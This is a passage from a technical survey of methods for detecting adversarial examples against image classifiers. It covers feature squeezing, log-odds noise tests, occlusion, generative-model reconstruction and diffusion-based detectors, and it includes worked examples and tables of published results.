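The harder test separates attacks that use the classifier's gradients from those that don't, then trains on one group and tests on the other. Accuracies ranged from 96.7% to 100%. However, the reported percentages match what 30 clean and 30 adversarial images would produce, and with 30 clean images the smallest false positive rate above zero is 3.3%. The true positive rates that the paper reports at a 1% false positive rate are therefore less precise than they look.

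The attacks could also change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255. The experiments include no clean images with equally strong random noise added, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise heavy noise. The only outside baseline is another graph-based detector. Building one graph for the ResNet took 16 to 21 seconds according to the paper's timing measurements, although an earlier passage gives 15 to 25 milliseconds.

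*GraphRectify* uses a much smaller graph of four nodes. Each node summarises one stage of the network in 128 numbers, and the connections measure how similar the summaries are for the current image. Its main purpose is to let an engineer replace the classifier but keep the graph detector. New modules learn to translate the new classifier's activations into a form the fixed detector can use. The old classifier must keep running to guide the translation.

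Without this adaptation, the old detector had an AUC of only 29.9% on new classifiers, so it tended to rate clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Evidently, a path that is normal in one network may not be normal in another. With adaptation, the AUC averaged 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With only 1% of the new training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, with an AUC of 78.9% compared with 76.4% for the adapted one.

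*GraphRectify* used 10-step PGD for training and 20-step PGD as one of its four test attacks. The overlap is only partial, because every test attack also tried to evade the detector. The AUCs therefore come from a harder test than one with attackers unaware of the detector. But all the baselines were variants of the same detector, so the results don't show how it compares with LID, NIC or Recovery Testing.

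### Readable layers, regular paths and attack confidence

Tests that assign a class at every layer depend on the layers carrying readable information about the classes. In the CIFAR-10 network that Katzir and Elovici studied, the classes overlapped in the first layers and separated gradually, so a label change in an early layer was weak evidence that an input had been altered. If a network separated its classes only at the last layer, clean and altered inputs would both change labels there, and the sequence of labels would not help tell them apart. Recovery Testing doesn't need class labels, but the last hidden layer must retain enough information to reconstruct the earlier layers.

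Clean inputs must also follow regular paths. Yun and colleagues found that large changes in the source of the images could cause too many false alarms. In five tests, recalibrating on clean images from the new source brought the false positive rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, against a target of 5%. Recalibration helps less with a single clean image that is hard to classify, like the 4 in the worked example.

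Making an attack more confident by raising kappa usually requires a larger change to the image. If that change only pushes the last activations further into the wrong class, the path still switches to that class late and looks just as unusual. But if the change also alters earlier layers, the switch may happen earlier and the path may look more ordinary, as in the row of the worked example where the altered 7 scores −2.1, close to the clean 7's −1.6.

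The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Katzir and Elovici set kappa to 0 for handwritten digits and 5 for CIFAR-10, but they also changed the network and several other attack settings, so comparing the two AUCs can't isolate the effect of confidence. Their 92% on CIFAR-10 shows that a path test can detect errors with a logit gap of at least 5. Perturbation size had almost no correlation with the detector's score on CIFAR-10 (0.009), which is encouraging, but size isn't the same as confidence. *NeuroTrace* and *GraphRectify* didn't vary attack confidence, and neither did the main comparisons in *A Few Large Shifts*.

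## Inconsistent predictions when the input is transformed

Inconsistency methods run an image through the network before and after a change that shouldn't alter its true label, such as slight blurring. If the network labels a digit 1 before blurring and 7 afterwards, the first label probably depended on fine detail that people don't need in order to read the digit.

Lust and Condurache list two detectors of this kind for adversarial examples. The one by Liang and colleagues (2018) rounds off the pixel values, smooths the image and flags it if the label changes. The better-known one, feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), compares probabilities instead of labels. It is based on the idea that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the surplus.

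### Feature squeezing

The detector discards detail in up to three ways:

- Colour depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a smaller number of levels. For a depth of i bits, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window, usually 2 by 2 pixels. This removes isolated black or white pixels but preserves edges.
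- Non-local smoothing searches a larger area for patches that look alike and replaces each patch with their average.

The network classifies the original image x and the squeezed image x̃. The score is the L1 distance between the two lists of probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

s = |p₁(x) − p₁(x̃)| + … + |pₘ(x) − pₘ(x̃)|.

The score ranges from 0 to 2. If the probabilities of two classes change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7), each changes by 0.6, so the score is 1.2.

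Different squeezers undo different attacks, so the detector calculates a score for each squeezer and keeps the largest. But on a clean image, the largest score comes from the squeezer that did the most damage. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean images score above it, which requires no adversarial examples. The table shows the results on new images.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
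|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

A score of 1.2 would trigger an alarm on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. It is more than 400 times the threshold for handwritten digits, which is so low because squeezing hardly changes the predictions for clean digits.

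These rates may be slightly optimistic, since Xu and colleagues chose the combinations of squeezers that worked best against the attacks in the experiment. The false positive rates are also too high for a system in which attacks are rare. The true positive rate fell to 78.8% at a false positive rate of 0.4% on handwritten digits, and to 61.9% at a false positive rate of 1.28% on CIFAR-10.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to produce confident errors where they could, with these results on CIFAR-10:

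| Attack | Average L2 size | Average confidence | Correct label after median smoothing | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 84.9% | 38% | 20.8% |
| Basic iterative attack | 0.37 | 95.3% | 56% | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 73.5% | 83% | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity version | 0.45 | 98.2% | 84% | 98.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 version | 0.29 | 97.9% | 87% | 100% |

Confidence alone doesn't defeat the detector, which caught almost all of the most confident examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that it misses so many examples from FGSM and the basic iterative attack because those attacks make larger changes. This could explain the result for FGSM, but the iterative attack made smaller changes than the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner under both norms. How often smoothing restores the correct label is a better clue. The Carlini-Wagner search reduces the perturbation to what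 the attack needs, so removing a little of it may be enough to undo the attack. The basic iterative attack keeps any change that fits within its limit, so it may still work after smoothing removes some of that change.

DeepFool fits this pattern less well because it stops close to the boundary, where the score can't get very high. If only two classes have any probability and the more likely one has probability p, the score is at most 2p. In a near tie, p is about 0.5, so the score can reach only about 1.0, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold.

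In Xu and colleagues' own test on handwritten digits, an informed attacker succeeded on 68% of images when pixel changes were unlimited, but on only 1% when no pixel value could change by more than 0.3. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later found that stronger settings of existing attacks readily bypassed the combined detector with little visible distortion.

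### Two reasons for a prediction to move

Suppose the predicted label's logit exceeds the next highest by g, and the transformation reduces that gap by d. The label changes if d is larger than g. This can happen because g is small, meaning the input is near the boundary, or because d is large, meaning the label depends on something fragile that the transformation has destroyed.

The table applies this to hypothetical digits, considering only two classes for each. A negative gap means the rival class now has the higher score.

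| Input | Gap before | Reduction | Gap after | L1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, clearly written 7 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0.00002 |
| Clean digit between a 4 and a 9 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.49 |
| Altered 7, attack stopped at the label change | 0.5 | 6 | −5.5 | 1.24 |
| Altered 7, kappa of 5, fragile | 5 | 12 | −7 | 1.98 |
| Altered 7, kappa of 20, fragile | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.0007 |
| Altered 7, kappa of 20, not fragile | 20 | 1 | 19 | Almost 0 |

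With the threshold of 0.0029 for handwritten digits, feature squeezing would flag the ambiguous digit along with the first two altered 7s. The ambiguous digit and the clearly written 7 both lose 1 from their lead, but only the ambiguous digit changes label, because its lead was so small. Lust and Condurache consider the inconsistency principle less suited to uncertain ordinary inputs than to attacks, but predictions for such inputs also shift under transformation and cause false alarms.

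The thresholds for photographs are much higher, but a clean photograph can still exceed them. One whose gap changes from 2 to −2 scores 1.52, enough to raise an alarm on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

A confident adversarial example can pass these tests in two ways. The altered 7 whose gap falls from 20 to 8 is fragile, but its probability stays above 99.9%, so a score based on probabilities barely changes. The last altered 7 is neither near the boundary nor fragile, so tests of this kind can't detect it. Such cases are plausible if Ilyas and colleagues are right that attacks often add patterns that networks learn from real images. Those patterns may survive blurring or random noise, as they must in many ordinary photographs.

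### Noise and log-odds

A test that reads the logits directly can detect a loss of lead that the softmax hides. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise η to many copies of an image and measure how far each rival class catches up with the predicted one. For predicted class a and rival b, with logits z_a and z_b, the rival's gain is

G_b = average of [z_b(x + η) − z_a(x + η)] − [z_b(x) − z_a(x)].

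The difference between two classes' logits is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector standardizes each gain by subtracting the mean gain for clean images with that pair of classes and dividing by the standard deviation. It flags the image if any rival class's standardized gain reaches the threshold for that pair.

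When noise reduces the classifier's preference for 1 over 7 on the altered 7 from 20 to 8, the rival class, 7, gains 12. If the same gain for clean 1s has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a gain of 12 is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is very unusual. The detector can therefore flag the image even if its label doesn't change. Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the true class's probability faster than any other rival's, but usually not enough to make it the top prediction again.

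Random noise has no preferred direction, so it may seem odd that it should favour one class. Let g be the predicted label's lead over one rival. If g changed linearly with the pixel values, noise would raise it as often as it lowered it, and the average would stay the same. For a smooth function and small noise with variance σ² in every pixel value, the average change is about

(σ²/2) · Σ ∂²g/∂xᵢ².

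The average effect of noise depends only on the curvature of g. Noise lowers the lead on average if the image is at a peak of g, where most steps reduce g. This matches Roth and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as lying in narrow cones surrounded by the original class.

They also tested whether the detector was merely detecting closeness to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, attacked images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27. This is good evidence that fragility explains the result for PGD, the attack they mainly used. The evidence is weaker for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, because they leave the image almost on the boundary.

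The table shows the results against PGD, with changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
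| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The detection rate stayed nearly constant as the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 1,000, but it increased with the strength of the perturbation. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on the 7-layer network, the true positive rate was 91.6% at a false positive rate of 4.8%.

Feature squeezing shows the opposite pattern, detecting 100% of Carlini-Wagner examples but 55% of those from the basic iterative attack, a close relative of PGD. The two papers used different networks, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but we would expect this contrast if PGD gives the wrong class a lead that noise or smoothing can reduce but often can't reverse.

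In Roth and colleagues' own test with an informed attacker, the detector still caught 71.4% to 81.3% of attacked images. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that later work with a custom attack exposed flaws in the test.

### Learned transforms and occlusion

Tian and colleagues (2021) adjust the transformation during training. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes their detector as using a second classifier with the same structure as the original, except that it begins with a weighted wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse shapes from its fine detail. The detector scores how inconsistently the two classifiers respond and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

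The reasoning is that adversarial examples probably lie near highly curved parts of the decision boundary while clean inputs lie farther away, so a slight shift in the boundary would change the labels of attacked images but not those of clean ones. The distances Roth and colleagues reported are evidence against the general idea that attacked images are closer to the boundary, but their finding about noise fits the emphasis on curvature. The detector also resembles an ensemble because it compares two networks, and an adversarial example that transfers from the original classifier to the second one could evade detection.

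Covering part of the image is a cruder transformation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and classify the image at every position of the square. If H is the entropy of a prediction, pᵢ the list of probabilities at position i and n the number of positions, the score is

(H(p₁) + … + H(pₙ)) / n.

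The formula never compares one prediction with another, so the score doesn't measure how much predictions fluctuate, including how often the label changes, although Li and colleagues present it that way. If a clean digit gets 50% for a 4 and 50% for a 9 wherever the square is, the prediction never changes, but the score is 1 bit, ten times the default threshold of 0.1 bits. If the network labels an altered 7 as a 1 with certainty at half the positions and as a 7 with certainty at the other half, the score is 0.

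The score depends on how confident the model stays when a square covers part of the input. In a two-class problem, a probability of 98.7% at every position of the square, or a logit gap of about 4.3, gives a score of 0.1. An attack will evade the detector if it keeps the gap well above 4.3 at nearly every position.

The next table shows results for a 7 by 7 square and a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. JSMA is an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

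| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| Basic iterative attack | 81% | 56% |

The false positive rate varies because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't choose thresholds this way. Even with this advantage, the detector performs poorly against PGD and the basic iterative attack, which can continue well past the decision boundary. Li and colleagues observe that images from these attacks score much like clean images, and suggest that the perturbation has replaced features of the original class with features of the new one.

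They attribute the scores of other adversarial examples to closeness to the decision boundary, and the false alarms fit that explanation. The detector's accuracy fell for every attack when they used a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate and less certain about clean images. The detector's best result dropped from 96% to 78%, and its worst from 62.5% to 52%, barely better than guessing on a balanced test set.

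Not every detector that transforms its input relies mainly on inconsistency. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, study models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description. Their detector collects an image's similarity scores for a fixed set of general descriptions. If s(x) is the list of scores for image x, one of its measurements is

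average of ‖s(x) − s(a(x))‖ over several weak transformations a.

This inconsistency test uses the similarity scores directly, so a change can't be lost in the softmax. A second inconsistency test compares the model's internal representations of the image before and after each transformation. The detector also measures how far the scores are from those of clean training images, using a squared Mahalanobis distance, and how smoothly the scores vary among related descriptions. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, combines all these measurements. They make the detector a hybrid, with at least as much in common with metric methods as with feature squeezing.

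### Removing noise from complex images

Lust and Condurache argue that inconsistency methods tend to fail on complex datasets because simple noise reduction can't remove the perturbation without distorting important content. Xu and colleagues' results for colour depth reduction alone illustrate the problem. Each cell gives the threshold needed to keep false alarms on clean images to about 5%, followed by the detection rate across all attacks.

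| Colour depth | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.0005; 90.3% | 1.9997; 1.3% | 1.9942; 8.3% |
| 2 bits | 0.0002; 65.6% | 1.9967; 2.2% | 1.9512; 29.3% |
| 3 bits | — | 1.7822; 40.9% | 1.4417; 75.1% |
| 4 bits | — | 0.7930; 44.6% | 0.7996; 66.4% |
| 5 bits | — | 0.3301; 30.9% | 0.3528; 60.6% |

Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding pixel values to one bit removes very little detail. It also cancels any change of up to 0.3 to a pixel value that was below 0.2 or above 0.8. In a photograph, the same rounding removes so much detail that some clean images score nearly 2, the maximum. To avoid flagging them, the threshold must also be close to 2, which leaves almost no range of scores that the detector can flag. With milder rounding, clean images keep their labels, but more of the perturbation remains.

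Rounding can make a perturbation larger. At 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 17/255 apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8/255 moves about 8 in 17 of them to the next level, which increases their change to 17/255. The other 9 round to the same level as before, so their change disappears. The perturbation becomes patchy, which may break the pattern that misled the network, but its L2 size increases by almost half.

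Median smoothing was the best single squeezer on both sets of photographs, with detection rates of 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

The survey is right about the trade-off, but "fail" is too strong for a detector that catches about 85% of attacks on both datasets. The word does fit the results against FGSM, where the combined detector caught 20.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on ImageNet. Detection did not get steadily worse as images became more complex. The overall rate was slightly higher on ImageNet, but with more false alarms.

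One answer to the problem is to stop trying to remove the perturbation. Roth and colleagues use noise only to probe the logits, so it doesn't matter if the noisy image still has the wrong label. Their detection rates of over 99% on ImageNet appeared a year before the survey, which doesn't include the method in its comparison. A different solution is to choose changes that leave the important content alone. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) compares the classification of an image with those of copies that differ only in inessential aspects of style. (Other detectors reconstruct the image with a generative model.)

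In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) reports that randomly rescaling the input can destroy the perturbation and so reveal the attack. Segmentation usually involves detailed scenes, so this is further evidence that a simple transformation can reveal attacks even on complex images.

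The strongest counterexample to the survey's claim is still Roth and colleagues' work on ImageNet, which covers only PGD with changes of up to 2/255. They lacked the computing power to test the Carlini-Wagner attack and the informed attacker on ImageNet, so they tested those only on CIFAR-10.

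## Generative models of the training data

A generative model learns what clean images usually look like, so a detector can use it to look for detail that doesn't belong in an image. Blurring, by contrast, removes fine detail whether or not it belongs. Some generative models assign a probability to every image, and others produce new images that resemble the training data.

The case for using such a model as a detector rests on three premises:

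1. Natural inputs lie on or near the data manifold.
2. An adversarial change moves an input away from the manifold.
3. A model trained on clean inputs can measure how far away an input is.

Geometry gives some support to the idea that attacks move images off the manifold. If the manifold has 50 dimensions around an image and pixel space has 3,072, a change in a random direction has, on average, only 1.6% of its squared length along the manifold, and the rest takes the image off it. This doesn't prove the idea, because attack directions aren't random. Even if all three premises hold, sensor noise can also move an image off the manifold, and the detector would flag that too.

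Detectors measure the departure in different ways:

| Test | Sign of an attack | Uses the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The generative model gives the image a low probability | No |
| Reconstruction error | The generative model can't reproduce the image closely | No |
| Output comparison | The classifier's output changes when a reconstruction replaces the image | Yes |

Lust and Condurache describe the whole family in terms of output comparison, but likelihood and reconstruction error don't use the classifier. This gives them an advantage against confident errors, because an image's score doesn't depend on its label or logit gap. Even if an altered 7 has the last-layer activations of an ordinary 1, its pixels still show a 7 covered in faint noise.

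### Likelihood

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measure likelihood with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

(The counterpart for text is perplexity, which comes from a language model's predictions of each word.)

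A perturbation too faint for people to notice can greatly change this probability, because its effects on the probabilities of individual values multiply together. If it makes each of 3,072 values harder to predict by 0.01 bits, the image becomes about 1.8 billion times less probable.

To turn the probability into a test, Song and colleagues rank the new image among the training images. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is

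p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

The test needs no adversarial examples for calibration. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image that ranks above only 499 of them has a p-value of 1%. Rejecting images with a p-value of 1% or less should flag about 1% of clean images if the PixelCNN fits new images as well as those it trained on. It seems to have done so on CIFAR-10, where the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

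Song and colleagues tested their detector on adversarial examples made for a ResNet, with changes of up to 8/255. The detector worked especially well on FGSM and the basic iterative attack, which make larger changes. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples also differed noticeably from those of clean images.

Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, but the ResNet still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. Low probability evidently isn't enough to cause an error. This complicates Song and colleagues' explanation that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because these images are improbable and the classifiers have had too few similar ones to learn from. They suggest that neural networks share some built-in bias that helps them cope with random noise but not with attacks. Because noise lowers the likelihood, the detector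 may reject many grainy photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

### High likelihoods for the wrong images

A likelihood test also depends on the model giving low likelihoods to images unlike its training data. But in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kinds of images they had trained on.

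A simpler distribution shows how this is possible. Suppose 3,072 values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The most probable point has every value at 0, and its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near that point, and a typical one is about 55 units away. A plain grey image can be like that point, very easy to predict but unlike any photograph in the training data.

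PixelDefend uses a one-sided p-value, so an image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1, the least suspicious value. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their PixelCNN detects changes that lower an image's probability much more easily than changes that raise it.

Some attacks raise the density that a model assigns to an image. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) used another kind of density model and detected L2 attacks with some reliability. For PGD attacks under an L-infinity limit, however, raising the limit increased the density of the attacked images, and they became almost undetectable. The PixelCNN gave lower likelihoods to images attacked under an L-infinity limit, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the density model.

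Serrà and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 for the fact that simple images tend to get high likelihoods. They compress the image with a lossless format such as PNG and use the file length C(x), in bits, as a measure of complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − C(x).

The table applies this to three invented images, with every figure in bits per colour value. A higher difference is more suspicious.

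| Image | −log₂ p(x) | C(x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| House number | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.9 | 4.5 | −0.6 |

The house number looks the most normal of the three by likelihood alone, but the most suspicious after the correction. The correction was designed for out-of-distribution inputs, however, and may make attacks harder to detect. A perturbation that resembles noise makes an image both less probable and harder to compress, so subtracting the file length can offset the drop in likelihood. In the example, the attacked photograph looks slightly more normal than the clean one after the correction.

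### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from that list. For MagNet, a defence from 2017, Meng and Chen trained autoencoders on clean images only, in the hope that they would reproduce clean images well and adversarial ones badly. If R(x) is the rebuilt image, the detector score is the reconstruction error

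E(x) = ‖x − R(x)‖,

and the threshold comes from the errors on clean images.

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network that tries to tell these images from real ones. For a new image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

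‖G(z) − x‖².

The search finds the generator's nearest image to the input, and the distance between the two can serve as a detector score. It uses gradient descent from several random starting points, since any single run may get stuck. With 10 starting points and 200 steps from each, every input requires 2,000 gradient calculations.

Both methods work well only if the model reproduces clean images accurately. Suppose an autoencoder is typically off by 0.05 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the L2 errors if the reconstruction removes the whole perturbation and the perturbation is unrelated to the autoencoder's usual mistakes.

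| Image | Perturbation | Error when clean | Error when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 784 values | 0.3 in every value | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Colour photograph, 3,072 values | 8/255 in every value | 2.77 | 3.27 |
| Colour photograph, 3,072 values | L2 size of 0.29 | 2.77 | 2.79 |

The last row uses the average size of one set of Carlini-Wagner perturbations in Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing experiments on CIFAR-10. Reconstruction error probably varies by far more than 0.02 among clean photographs, since grass is harder to reproduce than sky, and this variation would hide the attack. A larger autoencoder might reproduce photographs more accurately, but it might also reproduce the perturbation, leaving the error small for attacked images too.

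Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, also criticise reconstruction for the computation it requires and the visible artefacts it leaves. They add that it is less effective against adversarial patches, which confine large changes to a small part of the image.

### Outputs before and after reconstruction

MagNet has another test for attacked images with small reconstruction errors. It runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and measures how much the probabilities differ, much as feature squeezing does with a smoothed copy. The logit gap matters again here, because it can shrink a lot while the softmax probabilities barely change. MagNet reduces this problem by dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax.

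The next table shows the effect on digits like those in the feature squeezing example, assuming that reconstruction shrinks the gaps by the same amounts. It uses the L1 distance for comparison with feature squeezing, although MagNet uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Input | Gap before → after | L1 score, no temperature | L1 score, temperature of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, clearly written 7 | 12 → 11 | 0.00002 | 0.04 |
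| Clean digit between a 4 and a 9 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Altered 7, fragile | 20 → 8 | 0.0007 | 0.38 |
| Altered 7, not fragile | 20 → 19 | Almost 0 | 0.02 |

Without a temperature, the ambiguous digit has by far the highest score. With a temperature of 10, its score is close to that of the clearly written 7, and the fragile altered 7 has clearly the highest score. At high enough temperatures, the score is roughly proportional to how much the gap shrinks, and the size of the original gap has little effect. The last altered 7 still passes, and catching it would require a reconstruction that removes more of what misled the classifier.

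The main purpose of PixelDefend was to produce such reconstructions. It goes through the image one colour value at a time and replaces each with the value, within a fixed distance of the original, to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares PixelDefend to MagNet, except that PixelDefend uses a single model for both detection and cleaning.

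Song and colleagues used the cleaned images for classification and didn't compare labels before and after cleaning. But their accuracy figures give a lower bound on how often the label changed. If accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, for instance, at least 7% of the images must have changed from a correct label to a wrong one. The figures below are for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

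| Images | Correct before cleaning | Correct after cleaning | Smallest possible share with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 85% | 7% |
| Random noise | 87% | 83% | 4% |
| FGSM | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Basic iterative attack | 0% | 46% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% | 74% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

A detector that compared these labels would catch at least 78% of Carlini-Wagner examples but flag at least 7% of clean images. Cleaning is also slow. One graphics card cleans 3.6 of these small images per second.

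After cleaning, the p-value test could barely distinguish Carlini-Wagner examples from unattacked images, but the ResNet still mislabelled 22% of the Carlini-Wagner examples. The attack did not cause all of these errors, since the ResNet also mislabelled 15% of unattacked images after cleaning. Still, an image can have an ordinary likelihood and be mislabelled.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that a stronger attack, using changes of the same size, cut the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend from the claimed 46% to 9%. The paper also describes an attack that partly circumvented Defense-GAN. The PixelDefend experiment tested the cleaning procedure, not the p-value.

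### Adversarial examples on the manifold

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, using artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. The two classes were the surfaces of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network that made no errors on millions of random points from the spheres. A search restricted to these surfaces still found points that the network misclassified.

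High-dimensional geometry makes such errors hard to avoid. Suppose a network mislabels one millionth of the inner sphere, all in a single round cap. A typical point on the sphere is then about 0.21 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. If the mislabelled points were scattered instead, a typical point would be even closer to one of them. Nearly every input can therefore be close to an error that random testing would almost never find.

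None of the tests would flag these points. They have the same probability as every other point on their sphere. A perfect generative model would reconstruct them exactly, so the classifier would give the same output for the reconstruction as for the input.

In 2019, Stutz, Hein and Schiele found similar cases in images, which may not behave like spheres. One of their datasets consisted of letters generated from known fonts and distortions, so they could restrict their search for errors to images this process could produce. They found adversarial examples among these images, and also on approximate manifolds that generative models had learned from other images. Ordinary attacks without this restriction usually left the manifold.

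Standard attacks generally seem to move inputs off the data manifold, as these detectors assume, but the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it. Stutz and colleagues treat errors on the manifold as ordinary failures to generalise. If they are right, training a better classifier would reduce such errors even though these detectors can't flag them.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise from images. At each noise level t, the model estimates

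∇ log pₜ(x),

the direction in which small changes would make a noisy image more probable fastest. Researchers call this quantity the score, but "density gradient" avoids confusion with a detector score.

A diffusion model can clean an image by adding noise, which drowns out the perturbation, and then removing both. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the risk with data clustered around −1 and 1, where a noisy value that started near 1 can end up near −1 after cleaning. About 2.3% of values that start at 1 cross the midpoint if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 16% do if it is 1. If the two clusters were different classes, output comparison would flag a clean image that switched clusters.

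Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, skip the reconstruction and use the density gradient itself:

1. Add noise to the image at a series of low levels: the first 20 of 1,000 for CIFAR-10, or the first 50 for ImageNet.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the density gradient at each level, then average the results. This average is the expected perturbation score.
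3. Do the same for a set of clean images, and compare the results using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistical test that Grosse and colleagues applied to batches.

With a single test image, the average similarity to the clean images is usually the only part of the MMD that varies from image to image. The final step is therefore much like Feinman and colleagues' kernel density score, but it uses density gradients instead of activations.

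The density gradient can reveal small changes in directions where natural images barely vary. For example, if a value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, changing it by 0.03 changes the density gradient by 0.03/s², which is about 0.5 when s is 0.25 but 300 when s is 0.01. Changes off the manifold therefore affect the gradient far more than changes along it. The Mahalanobis distance weights activations in a similar way. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would reduce the change of 300 to about 12, so too much noise destroys the signal. Zhang and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the noise level when they used only one, and that averaging over several levels made the results more stable.

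The table shows the range of AUCs across twelve attacks on an ImageNet classifier, and the time per image. "Size of the average gradient" means using only the length of the expected perturbation score, without the MMD.

| Detector | Changes of 1/255 | Changes of 4/255 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 72.7% to 86.0% | 70.0% to 98.1% | 0.029 |
| LID | 75.0% to 87.3% | 76.6% to 98.3% | 0.020 |
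| Mahalanobis distance | 73.1% to 87.9% | 86.1% to 98.6% | 0.069 |
| Size of the average gradient | 54.6% to 69.4% | 71.7% to 99.9% | — |
| Full diffusion detector | 95.5% to 99.97% | 100% | 2.369 |

On CIFAR-10, the full detector's AUC was at least 99.9% for every attack at 4/255. If anything, the comparison favours kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance, because Zhang and colleagues calibrated those detectors on the same attack used to test them.

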